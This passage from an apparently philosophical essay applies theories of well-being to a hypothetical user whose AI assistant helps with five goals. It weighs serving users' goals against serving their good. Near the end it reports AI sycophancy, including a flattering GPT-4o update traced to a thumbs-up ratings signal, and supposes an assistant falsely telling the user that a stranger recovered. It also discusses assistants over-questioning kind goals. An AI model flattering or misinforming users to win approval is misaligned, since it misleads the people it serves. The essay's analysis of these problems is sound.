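- She wants the government to protect a wetland she will never see, with a strength of 5. She approves a form letter, the assistant sends it, and the government protects the wetland.
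- She wants a sick stranger to recover, with a strength of 4. With the assistant's help she raises money for the treatment, which works.
- She wants to testify that her employer hid a safety fault, with a strength of 7, for the sake of the people at risk. The assistant helps her prepare. She testifies and loses her job.

The table adds up her satisfied desires. It leaves out any pleasure she takes in the results and, for now, the lost job.

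| What Ruth wanted | Unrestricted theory | Success Theory | Existence condition | Only committed goals | Only desires for her own sake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her essays published | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Her son in work | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| The wetland protected | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The stranger cured | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| To testify | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| **Total** | **33** | **15** | **7** | **28** | **11** |

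The unrestricted theory counts everything at full strength, including the wetland, to which Ruth gave perhaps a minute of her time.

The Success Theory counts the essays, which are her work, and the testimony, which is something she does. The testimony is less certain to count, because Ruth may only want the fault to come to light and be just as happy if a colleague testified. In that case her desire is about the people at risk, and her total falls to 8.

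The existence condition gives the strangest result, because the only success that benefits Ruth is the testimony that makes her lose her job. A magazine could publish her essays after her death, and her son could find work then too, so neither desire counts. Her desire to testify does count, because she can't testify without existing. If the theory also requires that she want to testify because of her own involvement, and she doesn't, then none of the three successes benefits her.

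If only committed goals count, Ruth benefits from everything except the wetland, because approving a form letter is hardly a commitment. This simple version of the view still counts how strong her desires are, but treats commitment as all or nothing. On von Kriegstein's own model, the wetland would get a small score because she approved the letter, and the scores for her other goals would depend on how committed she was to them.

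If only the desires she has for her own sake count, she benefits from the essays and from the part of her wish about her son that is for herself, but not from her testimony.

On Forrester's view, Ruth's total also depends on what the assistant tells her. Suppose she knows about the essays, the job and the testimony, but will hear about the wetland and the stranger only if the assistant sends her a message. If it does, and she still wants both things, all five desires count and her total is 33. If it doesn't, her total is 24. The message would be worth 9 to her, more than getting her essays published, not counting any pleasure she takes in the news. It is hard to believe that a short message could do her so much good.

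### Whether the success is still hers

Ruth did much of the work herself, but people increasingly hand over whole tasks. In its September 2025 Economic Index report, Anthropic found that the share of Claude conversations in which users delegated a complete task had risen from 27% to 39% in about eight months.

Sometimes a person who hands over the work doesn't get what they wanted. Von Kriegstein notes that Bykvist distinguishes goals from mere wishes by their content, since a person with a goal wants to be involved in bringing the result about. Von Kriegstein doesn't think this solves the scope problem, but it is useful here. Suppose 3 of the 8 units in Ruth's desire about the essays are for readers to come across certain ideas, and 5 are for her to have written something worth publishing. If the assistant only finds the magazine, she gets both. If she types one sentence and the assistant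 writes the essays, the first part is satisfied and the second is frustrated, so she scores 3 − 5 = −2, even on the unrestricted theory.

Her wish about her son may be different. If she just wants him to have a job, it doesn't matter whether she or the assistant finds the vacancy. She still gets 9 on the unrestricted theory and 3 on the theory that counts what she wants for her own sake.

If only goals count, the answer is less clear, because assistants let people do a lot with very little commitment. Writing to four hundred politicians by hand takes weeks, and few people would do it for a cause they hardly cared about. With an assistant, it takes one instruction. Suppose two users give that instruction, and one has resolved to write every letter herself if the assistant fails, while the other would forget about it. Von Kriegstein counts a resolution to act as commitment, so on this view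 the first user benefits more if the campaign succeeds, but the assistant can't tell from the instruction which user is more committed.

The contribution version has trouble with the same case, because both users contributed equally to the outcome and neither made much effort. Giving the instruction is rather like Abe pressing a button on his remote control, so on this version success would hardly be better for either user than a windfall.

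The conclusion is more reassuring if we measure by what a person has sacrificed, as Portmore does. Suppose Ruth gives up her evenings for months to raise money for the stranger, which lowers her well-being by 10, and the cure makes up for 6 of that. She is still 4 worse off. If the assistant raises the money overnight, the cure doesn't make up for any sacrifice, but she has also lost nothing. On this view, she can achieve less by delegating without being worse off, unless she would have enjoyed the work or learned from it.

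Whose success it is may depend more on who made the decisions than on who put in the effort. An architect lays no bricks, but a good building is her achievement because she made the decisions that made it good. If Ruth chooses the arguments for her essays, rejects several drafts and notices where the reasoning fails, she has shown some of the competence that von Kriegstein thinks achievement requires. The essays are much less her achievement if she approves the first drafts without reading them.

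Askell and colleagues draw a similar distinction about reliance on Claude. They accept reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but the situation is different if they have said they want to improve their skills. An assistant helping Ruth should therefore find out whether she wants to write the essays herself or have them written for her.

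### Serving the user's goals or the user's good

One position is that an assistant should help with any legitimate goal, whether or not achieving it benefits the user. This excludes goals like fraud or harassment, but Ruth doesn't have to show that the wetland will benefit her before the assistant sends her letter. We wouldn't think much of a friend who helped us only with things that were good for us. Barrett could support his friend's local campaign without expecting the friend to benefit.

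The disagreement between the theories also supports this position, since Ruth's total could be anything from 7 to 33 depending on which theory is right. If developers built the own-sake theory into an assistant devoted to her good, it would put her essays ahead of her son's job, by 8 to 3, although she wants the job more. The assistant would be applying a disputed theory that she might well reject.

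In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says that its own goal is to benefit humanity, but that it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. It argues that training them to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society would mean deciding moral questions at a very broad level. A company that trained models to follow its view of what is good for each user would have similar power over people's private lives.

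The other position is that an assistant should also attend to the user's good and point out when a goal requires a sacrifice. People who care a lot about a goal often overlook what they will have to give up for it. Ruth may not realise that her employer could dismiss her, or that a lawyer might be able to protect her. An assistant that polished her statement without mentioning any of this would have let her down, even though it did what she asked.

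It is difficult to instruct an assistant to point out sacrifices, however, because the theories disagree about what counts as one. Suppose Ruth wants to keep her job with a strength of 6, for her own sake. Considering only this desire and her desire to testify, the results are:

| | Unrestricted theory | Only desires for her own sake |
|---|---|---|
| She testifies | 7 − 6 = 1 | −6 |
| She stays silent | 6 − 7 = −1 | 6 |

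On the unrestricted theory, testifying makes her slightly better off, so there is no sacrifice to point out. If only the desires she has for her own sake count, testifying makes her worse off by 12.

An assistant that comments on sacrifices could also discourage generosity. If it flagged every goal that didn't benefit the user, it would question Ruth's letter and her fundraising but never her essays. Even if each comment were true, people who hadn't asked for such advice might become less kind if they kept hearing that their kindness did nothing for them.

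Both problems become much smaller if the assistant describes the risks to Ruth and leaves out the verdict on her well-being. It can tell her that she may lose her job, what legal protection she might have and how long it could take to find other work. She can use this information whatever she thinks well-being is. The assistant should be just as ready to mention bad effects on other people, for instance if one of her essays would embarrass her son. If she replies that she knows all this and wants to go ahead, it should help her as well as it can.

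Both companies recommend something close to this. OpenAI wants its model to tell the user they might regret the angry email, then leave the decision to them. Askell and colleagues say that if a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should still try to fix it the user's way.

An assistant should mention some losses more than once. If a user gives her rent money to strangers online week after week, she may be ill or the victim of a fraud. The scope problem is no reason for the assistant to stay quiet, because she is losing her home and her security, and nearly every theory of well-being counts these losses as bad for her.

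The two positions still conflict when the user leaves the choice to the assistant. Suppose Ruth gives it £500 and asks it to spend the money on whatever is best for her. It could pay for an editor, who would get her essays published, or for a course that would get her son a job. On the unrestricted theory, the course is better for her, by 9 to 8. If only desires for her own sake count, the editor is better, by 8 to 3. The assistant can't avoid the scope problem by following her instructions, because they require it to judge what is good for her. If she had asked it to spend the money on what mattered most to her, it should have chosen the course. It would be sensible to ask her whether she meant what is best for her or what matters most to her.

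### Completed tasks and satisfied users

Task completion doesn't measure how much an assistant benefits its user. Ruth's assistant completed all five of its tasks, and its score is the same whether her total is 7 or 33, even when she loses her job. The form letter counts for as much as her son's applications. If the assistant had written the essays for her, it would have recorded a success even though she scored −2. A completed task may not even satisfy the desire behind it, since the assistant finishes its task by sending the letter, whatever the government then does to the wetland.

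Approval ratings have different faults. They usually record how someone feels about an answer soon after reading it. If the assistant told Ruth that the stranger had recovered, she would probably give the message the same rating whether it was true or false, just as the deceived businessman was as contented as the man whose family loved him. A user may also give a high rating out of gratitude for help with something that was bad for them. Ruth might value the help with her testimony more than anything else the assistant did, although she lost her job as a result.

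Experiments suggest that people prefer answers that may not serve them well. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments, with 1,604 participants, on personal conflicts. Participants whose model took their side became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again. Some of them may have been in the right, so this doesn't prove that the flattery harmed them, but their ratings would have favoured the flattering model either way.

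Training on such ratings can make the problem worse. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering. The company later said the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought the update's changes had weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

Developers could learn more by contacting users some months later and asking separately whether they are glad the assistant helped and whether their own lives have gone better because of it. Ruth might answer yes to the first question and no to the second about her testimony, a difference that a single rating would hide. She might also be glad of the help with the wetland but not know whether her own life had gone better because of it, even if she knew everything that had happened.
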